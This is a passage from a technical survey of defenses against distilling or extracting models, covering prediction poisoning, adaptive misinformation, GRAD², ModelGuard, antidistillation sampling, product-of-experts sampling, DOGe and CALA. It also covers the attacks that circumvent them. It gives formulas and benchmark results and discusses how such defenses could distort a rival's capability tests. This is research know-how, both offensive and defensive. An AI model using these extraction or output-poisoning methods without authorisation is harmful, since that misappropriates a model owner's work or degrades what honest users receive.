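$$\max_{\tilde{y}} \left\| \frac{G^{\mathsf T}\tilde{y}}{\|G^{\mathsf T}\tilde{y}\|} - \frac{G^{\mathsf T}y}{\|G^{\mathsf T}y\|} \right\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k |\tilde{y}_k - y_k| \le \varepsilon .$$

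The sum on the right is the L1 distance, which ranges from 0 to 2. Here $\varepsilon$ limits this distance, not the KL divergence. The algorithm tries each vector that puts all its probability on one class, picks the one that changes the gradient's direction most, and blends it with the original vector until the distance reaches $\varepsilon$. An optional constraint keeps the top class unchanged. The owner computes $G$ on a proxy student, and Orekondy and colleagues got their best results from one with random, untrained weights.

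In its unconstrained form, the defense lowered student accuracy on MNIST from 99.1% to 69.8%, while teacher accuracy fell by less than 1 point from 99.4%. On CUB200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, student accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and teacher accuracy fell by 2 points from 80.4%.

The defense reduces accuracy only slightly because a distance budget of $\varepsilon$ lets it move at most $\varepsilon/2$ of the probability between classes, so a top class that leads by more than $\varepsilon$ stays on top. Teachers tend to be confident on images like those they were trained on and less confident on a distiller's unfamiliar ones. A budget just below 1 can therefore change the labels of many of the distiller's images but few test images.

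However, the gradient doesn't turn very far. Orekondy and colleagues measured the angle on CIFAR-10 with a defense that knew the student's parameters exactly. At budgets that kept the teacher within 10% of its normal accuracy, the average turn was about 25 degrees, so the student still moved in mostly the right direction, but more slowly. The average turn passed 90 degrees, the point beyond which training harms the student, only at the maximum budget of 2.

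Kariyappa and Qureshi noticed a related weakness. When they raised the strength of prediction poisoning until the teacher's accuracy fell to zero, students on two datasets still reached nearly 50%, because the altered vectors remained correlated with the original ones. Their own method, adaptive misinformation, instead switches to a different model when a picture looks unusual. The service returns

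$$y' = (1-\alpha)\, f(x) + \alpha\, \hat{f}(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{\nu(y_{\max}-\tau)}},$$

where $f$ is the real classifier, $y_{\max}$ is its top probability and $\tau$ is a threshold. With $\nu = 1000$, the formula is practically a switch. Above the threshold the customer gets the real prediction, and below it the customer gets the output of $\hat{f}$, a model that its owner trained to give the correct class a low probability.

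On Flowers-17, a set of pictures of 17 kinds of flower, adaptive misinformation cut student accuracy to 14.3%, compared with 63.6% for prediction poisoning. Both defenses lowered the teacher's accuracy from 98.2% to about 91%.

Kariyappa and Qureshi also considered a distiller who keeps only the confident answers, since those probably come from the real classifier. They argued that few of a distiller's queries would get a confident answer, and that an owner could adjust the two models to make their confidence look similar. They didn't test either argument against such a distiller.

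Adaptive misinformation would be a poor choice for a test between rivals, because it returns wrong answers when the model has low confidence. A test for dangerous capabilities consists largely of unusual and difficult tasks, and the model is likely to have low confidence on many of them, so the evaluator would receive wrong answers on the test itself.

Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, returned to gradients and simplified the problem. Their method, gradient redirection, pushes the student toward a direction $z$ of the owner's choosing:

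$$\max_{\tilde{y}} \; \tilde{y}^{\mathsf T} G z,$$

under the same budget. The product $Gz$ has one entry per class, which measures how far training on that class would push the student toward $z$. This is a linear program, and a simple greedy rule solves it exactly: take $\varepsilon/2$ of probability from the classes with the lowest entries and give it to the class with the highest. If dog had the highest entry and cat the lowest, a budget of 0.2 would turn the cat picture's vector into 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. The method also avoids computing $G$ in full, so its cost doesn't grow with the number of classes as it does for prediction poisoning.

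The complete defense, GRAD², uses the same $z$ for every picture so that the pushes add up instead of canceling. It computes the pushes on a proxy student trained on the distiller's queries. The experiments assume that the owner sees all the queries before answering any, which is usually impossible for a live service.

Mazeika and colleagues compared the defenses at settings that lowered the teacher's accuracy equally. The table shows student accuracy when each defense lowered the teacher's accuracy by 1 point and the distiller used images similar to the test images.

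| Defense | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 64.5% | 59.7% |
| Random wrong class mixed in | 90.2% | 61.5% | 51.5% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 89.6% | 61.8% | 46.2% |
| Prediction poisoning | 87.4% | 57.0% | 50.4% |
| GRAD² | 83.6% | 56.6% | 45.9% |

GRAD² came first in every column, but the accuracy losses were much smaller than in the earlier papers. On the bird pictures, mixing in a random wrong class lowered the student's accuracy by more than half as much as GRAD² did, without using gradients. Adaptive misinformation hardly affected the CIFAR-10 student, whose queries no longer looked unusual. It clearly beat GRAD² on the birds when the distiller had only unrelated pictures, lowering the student's accuracy to 35.3%, compared with 42.1% under GRAD².

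These results also depend on allowing large changes to the vectors. With the average L1 distance limited to 0.1, GRAD² lowered the CIFAR-10 student's accuracy only from 91.0% to 90.5%. With a limit of 0.5, accuracy fell to 84.5%.

The "nasty teacher" of Ma and colleagues (2021) builds the perturbation into the model's weights. During training, the teacher learns to give the correct class a high probability while keeping the rest of its vector as different as possible from an ordinary model's. In simplified form, it minimizes

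$$-\log p_{\text{correct}} - \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ordinary}}),$$

where $\omega$ sets the balance between the two aims. The top class usually survives, though nothing guarantees it. Because the owner retrains the whole model, an evaluator would also be testing a different model from the original. Jandial and colleagues (2022) later adapted the distillation procedure to nasty teachers and trained considerably better students from them.

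### Training on labels alone

By the same-distribution argument, a defense that never changes the top class can't hurt a distiller who trains only on labels. It can at most remove the advantage a distiller would gain from training on the probabilities.

The size of that benefit depends mostly on the number of classes. When Orekondy and colleagues reduced an undefended service's output to the top label, student accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, but by as much as 23.4 points on CUB200. A student can learn the boundaries between ten classes from a few thousand labels, but when it must distinguish 200 similar bird species, information about which other species the teacher rated almost as likely helps a great deal.

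Early experiments showed that a distiller could largely get around the reverse sigmoid by training on labels alone. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues found that a student trained this way agreed with the teacher 78% of the time, close to the 82% reached without any defense. They had expected this and argued that the defense was still worthwhile, because a distiller using only labels needed 19,200 queries to reach the agreement that 4,800 undefended queries would have given. But they put the price of image classification at $1 to $10 per 1,000 queries, so 19,200 queries would cost at most $192.

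The version of prediction poisoning that keeps the top class failed in the same way, and students recovered up to 100% of their original accuracy. Orekondy and colleagues replied with the version that lowers the defended model's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, that version still kept a student trained only on labels 9 points below the accuracy it reached without the defense. The results for GRAD² were similar. Students trained on its labels usually did worse than those trained on its altered vectors, but they did better when the perturbation was strong.

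Later distillers learned to get more information from labels. *Black-Box Dissector* (Wang et al., 2021) trains a rough student, finds the part of each picture that most influences the student's answer, erases that part, and sends the picture to the service again. If the service first answered "Anna hummingbird" and now answers "common yellowthroat", the distiller has learned the second choice that the missing probabilities would have revealed. Then, without further queries, the distiller randomly erases parts of new pictures, averages the student's predictions on them, and uses the averages as extra training targets. This keeps the student from memorizing wrong labels.

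With 30,000 queries against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, this student reached 80.5%, compared with 74.4% for a basic label-only student. A strong setting of adaptive misinformation cut the basic student to 55.0% but the new student only to 74.4%, while the teacher fell from 91.6% to 85.1%. Prediction poisoning at its stronger setting cut the basic student to 58.0% and the new student to 79.2%. The teacher lost 2 points, more than the new student's 1.3.

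Some of this advantage depends on sending altered pictures back to the service, which an evaluator with a fixed set of outputs couldn't do. Such an evaluator could still use the averaging step, which raised the new student's score against adaptive misinformation from 61.8% to 74.4%.

### Undoing the perturbation

A distiller can try to recover the original probabilities from the altered ones. The reverse sigmoid has no simple inverse, because two different original values can produce the same altered value. Lee and colleagues trained a small network to recover the original vectors, but a student trained on the recovered vectors agreed with the teacher only 22% of the time, less often than a student trained directly on the altered vectors.

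*D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) did much better. The distiller trains several small classifiers of its own and applies the defense to their outputs. This produces as many pairs of original and altered vectors as the distiller wants, and a network trained on those pairs learns to recover the original vector from the altered one. A separate detector predicts which defense the service is using, so the distiller doesn't have to know in advance.

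Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) added a more direct attack in *ModelGuard*. A distiller that knows the defense can run it on a huge number of possible vectors and store the results in a table. When the service returns an altered vector, the distiller looks up every original that would have produced it and averages them. This average has the smallest expected squared error of any guess based on the altered vector.

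They then tested both attacks against the main defenses on four datasets. The table shows student accuracy on CUB200, where the teacher scored 82.2%. Adaptive misinformation lowered the teacher's accuracy by 1 point, and the other defenses preserved it.

| Defense | Altered vectors used as they come | After D-DAE | After table lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 57.7% | 61.4% | 71.4% |
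| Prediction poisoning, top class kept | 49.9% | 60.9% | 71.2% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 52.1% | 39.1% | 71.6% |
| ModelGuard-W | 32.1% | 23.1% | 67.7% |
| ModelGuard-S | 53.0% | 45.5% | 55.6% |
| Top label only | 49.1% | 48.9% | 33.8% |

The lookup attack cancelled the effect of all three older defenses, including on Caltech256, where the students ended within 0.3 points of the undefended 83.0%. These results are closer to a worst case than to what a typical distiller could achieve, because the distiller has to know the defense and its settings. A full table would also be impossibly large, so Tang and colleagues filled theirs with vectors close to the true originals, which a real distiller wouldn't know. D-DAE, which doesn't have that advantage, recovered about half of the accuracy the CUB200 student had lost to prediction poisoning and more than four-fifths on Caltech256, but it lowered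 the student's accuracy further against adaptive misinformation on CUB200.

Defenders responded with ModelGuard-W and ModelGuard-S. ModelGuard-W chooses the most damaging probability vector, assuming the distiller won't try to recover the original. It was by far the strongest defense against a passive distiller, but it lost nearly all of its effect when the distiller used table lookup.

ModelGuard-S limits what a distiller could recover about the original predictions. For each top class, the service keeps an ordered list of vectors it has already returned. When a new prediction arrives, it returns the first vector on the list within distance $\varepsilon$. If none is close enough, it returns the new prediction and adds it to the list. Many different original predictions therefore produce the same output, and the distiller can't tell which one it came from. Because the order is fixed, a repeated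 picture always gets the same output. If the service always chose the nearest vector, its answer for a picture could change as the list grew, and the change would reveal something about the original prediction.

None of the attacks brought a student above 55.6% on CUB200 or 75.2% on Caltech256 when the teacher used ModelGuard-S. Returning only the top label limited students to 53.3% and 75.8%. ModelGuard-S, the best available perturbation, therefore protected the teacher about as well as withholding the probabilities.

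Unlike returning labels alone, ModelGuard-S leaves honest customers some information about confidence. Tang and colleagues tested whether the top probability could still distinguish the kinds of images the teacher knew from unfamiliar ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ModelGuard-S scored at least 0.8 for budgets up to 0.75, while labels alone necessarily score 0.5. On CIFAR-10, where a student can learn nearly everything from labels, the best student still reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 87.9% without a defense.

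An evaluator who needs only the labels could ask for those alone, and the owner would have no reason to perturb the probabilities. With a language model, a distiller can still train on the text when the probabilities are hidden, so antidistillation sampling, which applies the gradient idea to language models, has to change which tokens the model chooses.

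## Laboratory tests of altered token sampling in language models

Under ordinary temperature sampling, a teacher with parameters $\theta_T$ that has written the text $x_{1:t}$ draws the next token with probability

$$\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t};\theta_T)\Big),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1 and $\tau$ is the temperature. A low temperature favors the likeliest tokens, and a high one spreads the choice more widely. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, add a second term inside the exponential, which makes a token more likely if training on it would harm a student.

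Altering token sampling blocks two workarounds that succeeded against the image classifiers. The distiller can't discard the altered probabilities and keep a clean label, because it receives only the altered text. It also can't recover the original prediction from a table of altered ones, because it sees only the token the teacher sampled.

### Deriving antidistillation sampling

The owner first chooses which ability to protect and a loss $\ell$ that measures how badly a model performs at it. The owner computes this loss on a proxy student with parameters $\theta_P$. In the experiments, $\ell(\theta_P)$ was the negative log-probability that the proxy assigned to the teacher's reasoning traces on held-out questions.

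Now suppose a distiller trains the proxy on a single candidate token. Let $w(x_{t+1})$ be the gradient of the proxy's log-probability for that token with respect to the proxy's parameters. One training step of size $\eta$ moves the parameters to

$$\theta_P^+ = \theta_P + \eta\, w(x_{t+1}),$$

and the loss on the protected ability changes by

$$\Delta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}) = \ell(\theta_P^+) - \ell(\theta_P).$$

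If $\Delta$ is positive, training on this token made the proxy worse, so the owner would like the teacher to write it. But calculating $\Delta$ directly is impractical. At every position, the owner would need to compute a separate gradient and evaluate the loss on all the held-out traces for each token in the vocabulary, which has more than 150,000 entries for the Qwen models in these experiments.

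The first shortcut is to consider a very small training step. Dividing by $\eta$ and letting it shrink to zero gives an inner product of two gradients:

$$\lim_{\eta\to 0}\frac{\Delta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})}{\eta} = \big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_P),\; w(x_{t+1})\big\rangle.$$

This is the gradient-based value function from the distillation game with its sign reversed, applied to one token. The first gradient doesn't depend on the token, so the owner can compute it once, before the teacher generates any text, and store it as $g$.

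That still leaves one gradient per token. The second shortcut uses the fact that an inner product is symmetric. It gives the rate at which the loss changes as the proxy learns the token, but also the rate at which the token's log-probability changes as the proxy's parameters move along $g$. The latter is cheap to estimate, because a single forward pass through a model gives the log-probabilities of all tokens at once. The owner stores two copies of the proxy, one moved a small distance $\epsilon$ along $g$ and the other moved the same distance the opposite way, and compares their predictions:

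$$\widehat{\Delta}(\cdot\mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P+\epsilon g) - \log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P-\epsilon g)}{2\epsilon}.$$

Because $g$ points toward higher loss, the first copy is slightly worse at the protected task than the proxy and the second is slightly better. The term is therefore large for tokens that the worse copy prefers. The teacher then draws its next token from

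$$x_{t+1} \sim \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_T) + \lambda\,\widehat{\Delta}(\cdot\mid x_{1:t})\Big).$$

Savani and colleagues call $\widehat{\Delta}$ a penalty, although a larger value makes a token more likely.

For example, suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their penalty terms are 0 and 2. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\tau = 1$, the first token keeps its weight of 0.6, since $e^0 = 1$, and the second gets a weight of $0.4 \times e^{1} \approx 1.09$. Dividing by the total of 1.69 gives probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64, so the second token is now more likely than the first. The KL divergence between the original and altered distributions is about 0.12 nats.

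### Setting the strength

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defense, and at $\lambda = 0$ the teacher samples normally. Its value means little on its own because it multiplies a quantity whose scale depends on the proxy and on details of the code. In one of Savani and colleagues' examples, a $\lambda$ of about 0.0025 gave a teacher accuracy of 82.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Allouah and colleagues used the same teacher and benchmark but needed 0.052 to reach 82.1%. Javaheri and colleagues used a smaller teacher, with 0.0316 for mild poisoning and 0.18 for heavy poisoning.

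The right value of $\lambda$ also depends on the proxy. When Allouah and colleagues replaced their 3-billion-parameter proxy with a 1.5-billion-parameter one and left $\lambda$ at 0.052, teacher accuracy fell to 21.4%. Cutting $\lambda$ to 0.027 brought it back to 81.6%. An owner therefore has to tune the defense on questions it can grade. If a rival's test is secret, the owner can't check beforehand that a setting harmless on its own questions is also harmless on the test.

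The temperature determines how large the penalty must be to override the teacher's own preferences. With $\tau = 0.6$, the value used in the experiments, the probability of the second token in the example would have risen from 0.34 to 0.58. Temperature matters more for unlikely tokens. At $\tau = 1$, a token with probability 0.001 overtakes one with probability 0.6 and no penalty once its $\lambda\widehat{\Delta}$ exceeds 6.4. At $\tau = 0.6$, it has to exceed 10.7. Savani and colleagues found that varying the temperature between 0 and 1 had little effect on the protection.

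The last setting, $\epsilon$, affects only the accuracy of the estimate. It is a distance in parameter space, not the fidelity budget written as $\varepsilon$ in the theory. If it is too large, the log-probabilities no longer change linearly between the two copies, and if it is too small, rounding errors obscure the difference because the models store numbers at low precision. Savani and colleagues chose 0.01 after comparing the estimate with an exact calculation of the inner product. The exact calculation protected the teacher about equally well but made sampling about eight times slower.

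The derivation covers one training step on one token, starting from the proxy's original weights. The approximation may therefore fail early in a real student's training, and only experiments can show whether the effect lasts.

### The original experiment

For the teacher, Savani and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from its larger R1. They used Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B as the student. They tested on GSM8K, on the contest problems of MATH, and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects.

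For each benchmark, they set aside 70% of the training questions for distillation and used the teacher's traces on the other 30% to compute $g$. The teacher then answered the distillation questions with the defense on, and the student trained on those answers for four passes. They had already tuned the training settings to maximize the gain from distillation on MATH, so the test used a competent distiller, but one that did not try to get around the defense.

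Any method that makes the teacher worse will tend to make the student worse too. Savani and colleagues therefore compared their method with ordinary sampling at increasingly high temperatures, which also degrades the teacher's outputs. At each level of teacher accuracy, they checked which method produced the less accurate student.

On MMLU, the undefended teacher scored 72% and a student trained on its traces scored up to 52%. Raising the temperature until the teacher lost 4% left the student at about 52%. With the same drop in the teacher's score, antidistillation sampling reduced the student's score to as low as 40%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the defense removed a little under half of the student's advantage over guessing.

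On GSM8K, altered sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89% and the student's from 65% to 56%, while the same teacher loss through temperature had no effect on the student. A 1-point change is close to the sampling error on a test of about a thousand questions, so the teacher's true loss is uncertain, but the student's 9-point drop is much harder to explain as noise. At a stronger setting that lowered the teacher to 70%, the student scored worse than it had before distillation. Ordinary sampling had the same effect only when the teacher fell to 20%. The score before distillation is a fair baseline because the student's prompt for that test included worked examples showing the expected answer format.

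The gains vary widely by benchmark. In slides presented at the NeurIPS conference, Savani and colleagues reported that the student lost roughly 10, 20 and 3 points on the three benchmarks when the teacher lost 5, and added the remark "Hard task, academic scale". A small student may learn so little from a hard benchmark that a defense has little to remove. The result is therefore hard to extend to capability tests, which consist mostly of hard tasks.

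High temperature is also a weak baseline. In one published example, the teacher still scored 80.5% at a temperature of 1.78, which is a far higher temperature than a commercial service would normally use. Such random mistakes have no consistent direction, so a student can average them out. Savani and colleagues therefore added a tougher comparison. They shuffled the penalties among the tokens and flipped some of their signs at random, which keeps the size of the perturbation but destroys the information about which tokens are harmful. The real penalties did better than the shuffled ones, so the gradient contributes something. But they also call shuffling a strong baseline, which suggests that some of the damage comes from noise of any kind, as it did with the random wrong classes mixed into the image classifiers' answers.

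The loss curves show how the defense works. As the student trained on altered traces, its loss on those traces fell while its loss on the held-out traces rose, because what it learned made it worse at the task. A distiller who watched only the training loss would see nothing wrong, but could detect the problem with a small set of trustworthy solutions.

### Why the student came from another family

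The proxy and the teacher must share a vocabulary because the formula adds their scores token by token, so an owner will normally pick a proxy from the teacher's family. A student from the same family would make the test unusually favorable to the defense, and in the extreme case the student would be the model whose gradients the owner had used. A Llama student has different weights and divides text into different tokens, so any harm to it must come from the text itself.

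This is the situation a real owner faces. Savani and colleagues also ran GSM8K tests with all three models from the Qwen family and with all three from the Llama family. The results were broadly similar, so the defense doesn't seem to depend on the proxy happening to match the student.

But the student was still close in size to the proxy and less than half as large as the teacher. A rival AI developer would probably train a model about as capable as the one it was testing. Such a student already has most of the knowledge that a 3-billion-parameter proxy lacks, so the proxy's gradient may be a poor predictor of what would help or harm it.

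The owner in the experiment also had more information than it would have in a rival's evaluation, because it computed $g$ on questions from the same benchmark later used to test the student. An owner facing a secret hacking test would have to guess which tasks to protect, using its own hacking problems as a substitute. The GSM8K student trained on about 5,200 traces, while an evaluation might release a few hundred. None of the three benchmarks involved tools or long sessions, and no student filtered its data or continued with reinforcement learning.

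### Product-of-experts sampling

Allouah and colleagues derived a simpler method from the distillation game by measuring an output's value as the teacher's log-probability for it minus the proxy's, instead of using a gradient. A student can probably learn the most from outputs that are likely under the teacher and unlikely under the proxy. Putting this value into the teacher's exponential tilt gives a weighted geometric mixture of the two models, which they call a product of experts.

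To write each token, the defended teacher runs one forward pass through the teacher and one through the proxy, both on the text so far. It then draws the token from

$$x_{t+1} \sim \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\big[(1-\gamma)\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_T) + \gamma\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)\big]\Big),$$

appends it to the text and repeats. The weight $\gamma$ runs from 0, which is the ordinary teacher, to 1, which is the proxy writing alone. The method needs no gradients, no held-out traces and no decision about which ability to protect.

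Suppose the teacher again gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the proxy gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.65$ and $\tau = 1$, the weights are $0.6^{0.35} \times 0.2^{0.65} \approx 0.29$ and $0.4^{0.35} \times 0.8^{0.65} \approx 0.63$. The second token's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.68. Because the mixture multiplies probabilities, a token with a near-zero probability under either model stays rare. This is probably why the traces remain more readable than those from antidistillation sampling, which can become garbled at strong settings.

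Allouah and colleagues compared the two methods using the same teacher, proxy and student as Savani and colleagues. The table gives their results for a passive distiller, averaged over three training runs.

| Benchmark and sampling method | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, ordinary | 87.2% | 57% | 1.00× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation | 82.1% | 34% | 2.93× |
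| GSM8K, product of experts | 81.6% | 39% | 1.64× |
| MATH, ordinary | 61.8% | 15% | 1.00× |
| MATH, antidistillation | 61.2% | 9% | 3.85× |
| MATH, product of experts | 60.1% | 9% | 2.33× |

The GSM8K rows independently confirm that antidistillation sampling hurts a passive student far more than it hurts the teacher. Libon and colleagues also report substantially lower student accuracy than with temperature sampling at the same teacher accuracy. Product-of-experts sampling gave somewhat less protection on GSM8K while hurting the teacher about as much. The standard errors on the students' MATH scores, 1.3 and 2.9 points, are too large to tell the two methods apart. Both defenses look considerably weaker against distillers who reweight the traces.

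Product-of-experts sampling remained usable with the smaller proxy without retuning. At the same $\gamma$ of 0.65, the teacher scored 78.0% on GSM8K and the passive student 45.2%. With antidistillation sampling, which was retuned, the student scored 39.8%. Both students scored higher than they had with the larger proxy, so using a smaller proxy seems to weaken the protection somewhat.

The settings in the table gave the 3-billion-parameter proxy more weight than the teacher (65% on GSM8K and 75% on MATH). Teacher accuracy fell only slightly, presumably because a modern model of that size can already solve many of these problems. In a test for dangerous capabilities, however, the most important tasks are those that only the strongest models can solve. The crucial tokens on those tasks are likely to have a higher probability under the teacher than under the proxy, and this method suppresses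 such tokens. The score could then fall between the capabilities of the two models.

### Running costs

Antidistillation sampling needs two proxy passes for every teacher pass, whatever the strength of the defense. Savani and colleagues used a proxy about half the teacher's size, so they estimated that the method doubles the computation. Allouah and colleagues found that it took nearly three times as long as ordinary generation on GSM8K and nearly four times as long on MATH. Product-of-experts sampling, which needs only one proxy pass, took 1.64 times as long as ordinary generation on GSM8K and 2.33 times as long on MATH. Its traces were often much shorter than the undefended teacher's, which may account for part of its speed advantage.

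For a commercial service, this overhead is a serious obstacle. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, rate the overhead of antidistillation sampling as high and note that it is hard to integrate into vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. An evaluation that produces a few hundred transcripts could tolerate triple the generation time. The enclave would be a greater complication, because it would have to hold the proxy (two copies of it for antidistillation sampling) as well as the teacher, and run sampling code that both sides had agreed on.

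Commercial providers have more reason to do the extra computation once, in advance. In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use the proxy only while training a small addition to the teacher's output layer, so the defended teacher can generate text without the proxy.

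## Laboratory tests of retrained output layers and rewritten reasoning

An owner can avoid running a proxy student at every token by retraining a small part of the teacher in advance or by editing each reasoning trace after the teacher finishes it.

### Retraining the last layer

A language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. Its output layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to produce a logit for every token in the vocabulary. In *DOGe*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) retrain only that matrix in the teacher model. The defense then applies to everything the teacher writes, whatever the sampling settings, and the owner can remove it by restoring the original matrix.

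The training data are the teacher's own responses to a set of questions. One part of the loss keeps the teacher accurate, and the other pushes its token probabilities away from those of a proxy student:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log P_t(y_t) \;-\; \lambda \sum_t m_t\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_t \,\|\, P_t^{\text{proxy}}\big).$$

Here $P_t$ is the teacher's distribution at position $t$. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens in the reasoning and 0 for tokens in the final answer, so the second term acts only on the reasoning. Li and colleagues print that term with a plus sign, which would move the teacher closer to the proxy, but they say in the text that the divergence should be larger.

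The idea is that a proxy's predictions show what small models learn easily, so text far from those predictions should be hard to learn from. The paper's theorem assumes that whatever is hard for the proxies is also hard for unseen students, which is most of what it is meant to prove. Product-of-experts sampling also hurts students, even though it moves the teacher toward its proxy, so distance from the proxy can't fully explain the harm.

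Li and colleagues trained the layer for 100 steps on GSM8K questions, using the same DeepSeek-distilled 7-billion-parameter teacher as Savani and colleagues. A 1-billion-parameter Llama student lost 12.9 points on GSM8K, 20.8 on MATH, and 18.9 and 9.0 on two sets of commonsense questions. A Gemma student of the same size lost 22.7, 20.4, 31.7 and 39.0 points on the same four tests. The losses on commonsense questions were large even though the defensive training used only mathematics.

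The baseline for these losses is unclear. One passage defines the "original" student as one distilled from the undefended teacher, but a figure caption describes it as the untrained model. If the caption is right, ordinary distillation may account for part of the drop, because the Gemma model was already instruction-tuned and fine-tuning it on long traces might have lowered its scores even without a defense.

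Dao and colleagues later ran DOGe from its official code on GSM8K, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. Some runs ruined the teacher's performance. With the usable versions, the student scored 55% to 57%, compared with about 57% after ordinary sampling, so the method gave almost no protection. It is also hard to tune. In the original tests, $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ gave only modest protection, and $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ reduced both teacher and student accuracy to near zero. Each new value of $\lambda$ requires another training run.

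### Logit adapters with a strength dial

Conflict-aware logit adapters (CALA), the method of Dao and colleagues, leave the output layer intact and add a small network beside it. From the hidden state $h_t$, this adapter computes a correction $A(h_t)$ to the ordinary logits $\tilde{z}_t$. The teacher then samples from

$$z_t = \tilde{z}_t + \delta\, A(h_t).$$

The constant $\delta$ sets the adapter's strength. At 0 the teacher is exactly the original model, and at 1 the adapter has its full effect. The owner can change $\delta$ without retraining.

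To train the adapter, Dao and colleagues take a proxy student and move a temporary copy of it one short step in the direction that makes it worse at imitating the teacher's traces. It plays much the same role as the worsened copy in antidistillation sampling. The adapter learns to shift the teacher's probabilities toward those of the worsened copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anti}} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_t^{\text{copy}} \,\|\, P_t\big)}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

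The comparison covers only the copy's 50 most likely tokens at each position, which keeps the teacher from producing nonsense. The weight $w_t$ is larger where the copy is less certain, because having several plausible continuations leaves more room to change the text. A second loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{util}}$, keeps the adapter's predictions close to the teacher's original ones and to those of one of the teacher's middle layers, which Dao and colleagues include to keep the text fluent.

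The two losses often conflict. If $g_{\text{util}}$ and $g_{\text{anti}}$ are their gradients, each training step follows $g_{\text{util}} + \lambda g_{\text{anti}}$, with

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \kappa - \frac{\langle g_{\text{util}}, g_{\text{anti}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{anti}}\|^2}\right).$$

The fraction measures how far the utility step already goes in the protective direction. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, a fraction of 0.6 means the utility step protects enough, so $\lambda$ is 0. If the fraction is −0.3, the utility step would undo some of the protection, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.8 and the combined step goes 0.5 in the protective direction.

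Dao and colleagues trained the adapter on 6,800 mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter proxy. They then compared it with antidistillation sampling, using the same teacher and student as Savani and colleagues. The table gives averages over three runs on GSM8K, at settings where the two defended teachers scored roughly the same.

| Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy, CALA | Student accuracy, antidistillation sampling |
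|---|---|---|
| about 89% | 56.1% | 60.5% |
| 83% to 85% | 52.2% | 56.3% |
| 79% to 80% | 47.7% | 50.8% |
| 66% to 68% | 39.2% | 40.4% |

The untrained student scored 43.5%, so ordinary distillation added about 14 points. When the teacher scored 79% to 80%, the student gained about 4 points with CALA and about 7 with antidistillation sampling. The 3-point difference is small but probably real, since the standard deviations across runs were 1.7 and 0.4 points. At the strongest setting, scores varied too much between runs to distinguish the methods.

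The baseline raises a bigger doubt. When Allouah and colleagues ran antidistillation sampling with the same teacher, proxy and student, the student's score fell to 34% while the teacher still scored 82%, which is much stronger protection than either method gave here. Differences in code, sampling temperature or student training might explain the gap, but CALA's lead may not hold against better-tuned antidistillation sampling.

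Dao and colleagues ran each setting once on the other benchmarks. On MATH, every trained student scored between 10.9% and 14.2%, with or without a defense, compared with 9.7% for the untrained student, so there was little improvement for a defense to remove. On MMLU, ordinary distillation raised the student's score from 25.6% to about 51%. The student scored 47.0% under CALA's strongest setting and 43.6% under antidistillation sampling.

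The result also depends on the student. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 4 to 8 points lower under CALA at all four settings. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model still scored 67.7% on GSM8K at CALA's strongest setting, compared with 54.3% under antidistillation sampling. But antidistillation sampling had an unrealistic advantage in the Qwen test, because it used the student itself as its proxy model.

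It is also uncertain which parts of CALA make it effective. In single runs, the student scored 34.2% with the complete method, 41.0% without the temporary worsening step, and 42.0% without the rule for conflicting gradients. Over three runs at the same setting, the complete method averaged 39.2% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so both differences could be due to chance.

CALA's clearest advantage over antidistillation sampling is its lower overhead. CALA took 22% longer than the undefended teacher to generate a batch of answers, while antidistillation sampling took about three and a half times as long as the undefended teacher and nearly doubled peak memory use. With CALA, an enclave would need to hold only the teacher and its adapter.

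### Rewriting the finished trace

A teacher model's owner can edit its finished reasoning traces without changing the model. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues let the teacher answer normally, then have an assistant model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrite the reasoning. The rewriting is meant to preserve the meaning and keep the answer correct, although the assistant also corrected some of the teacher's mistakes.

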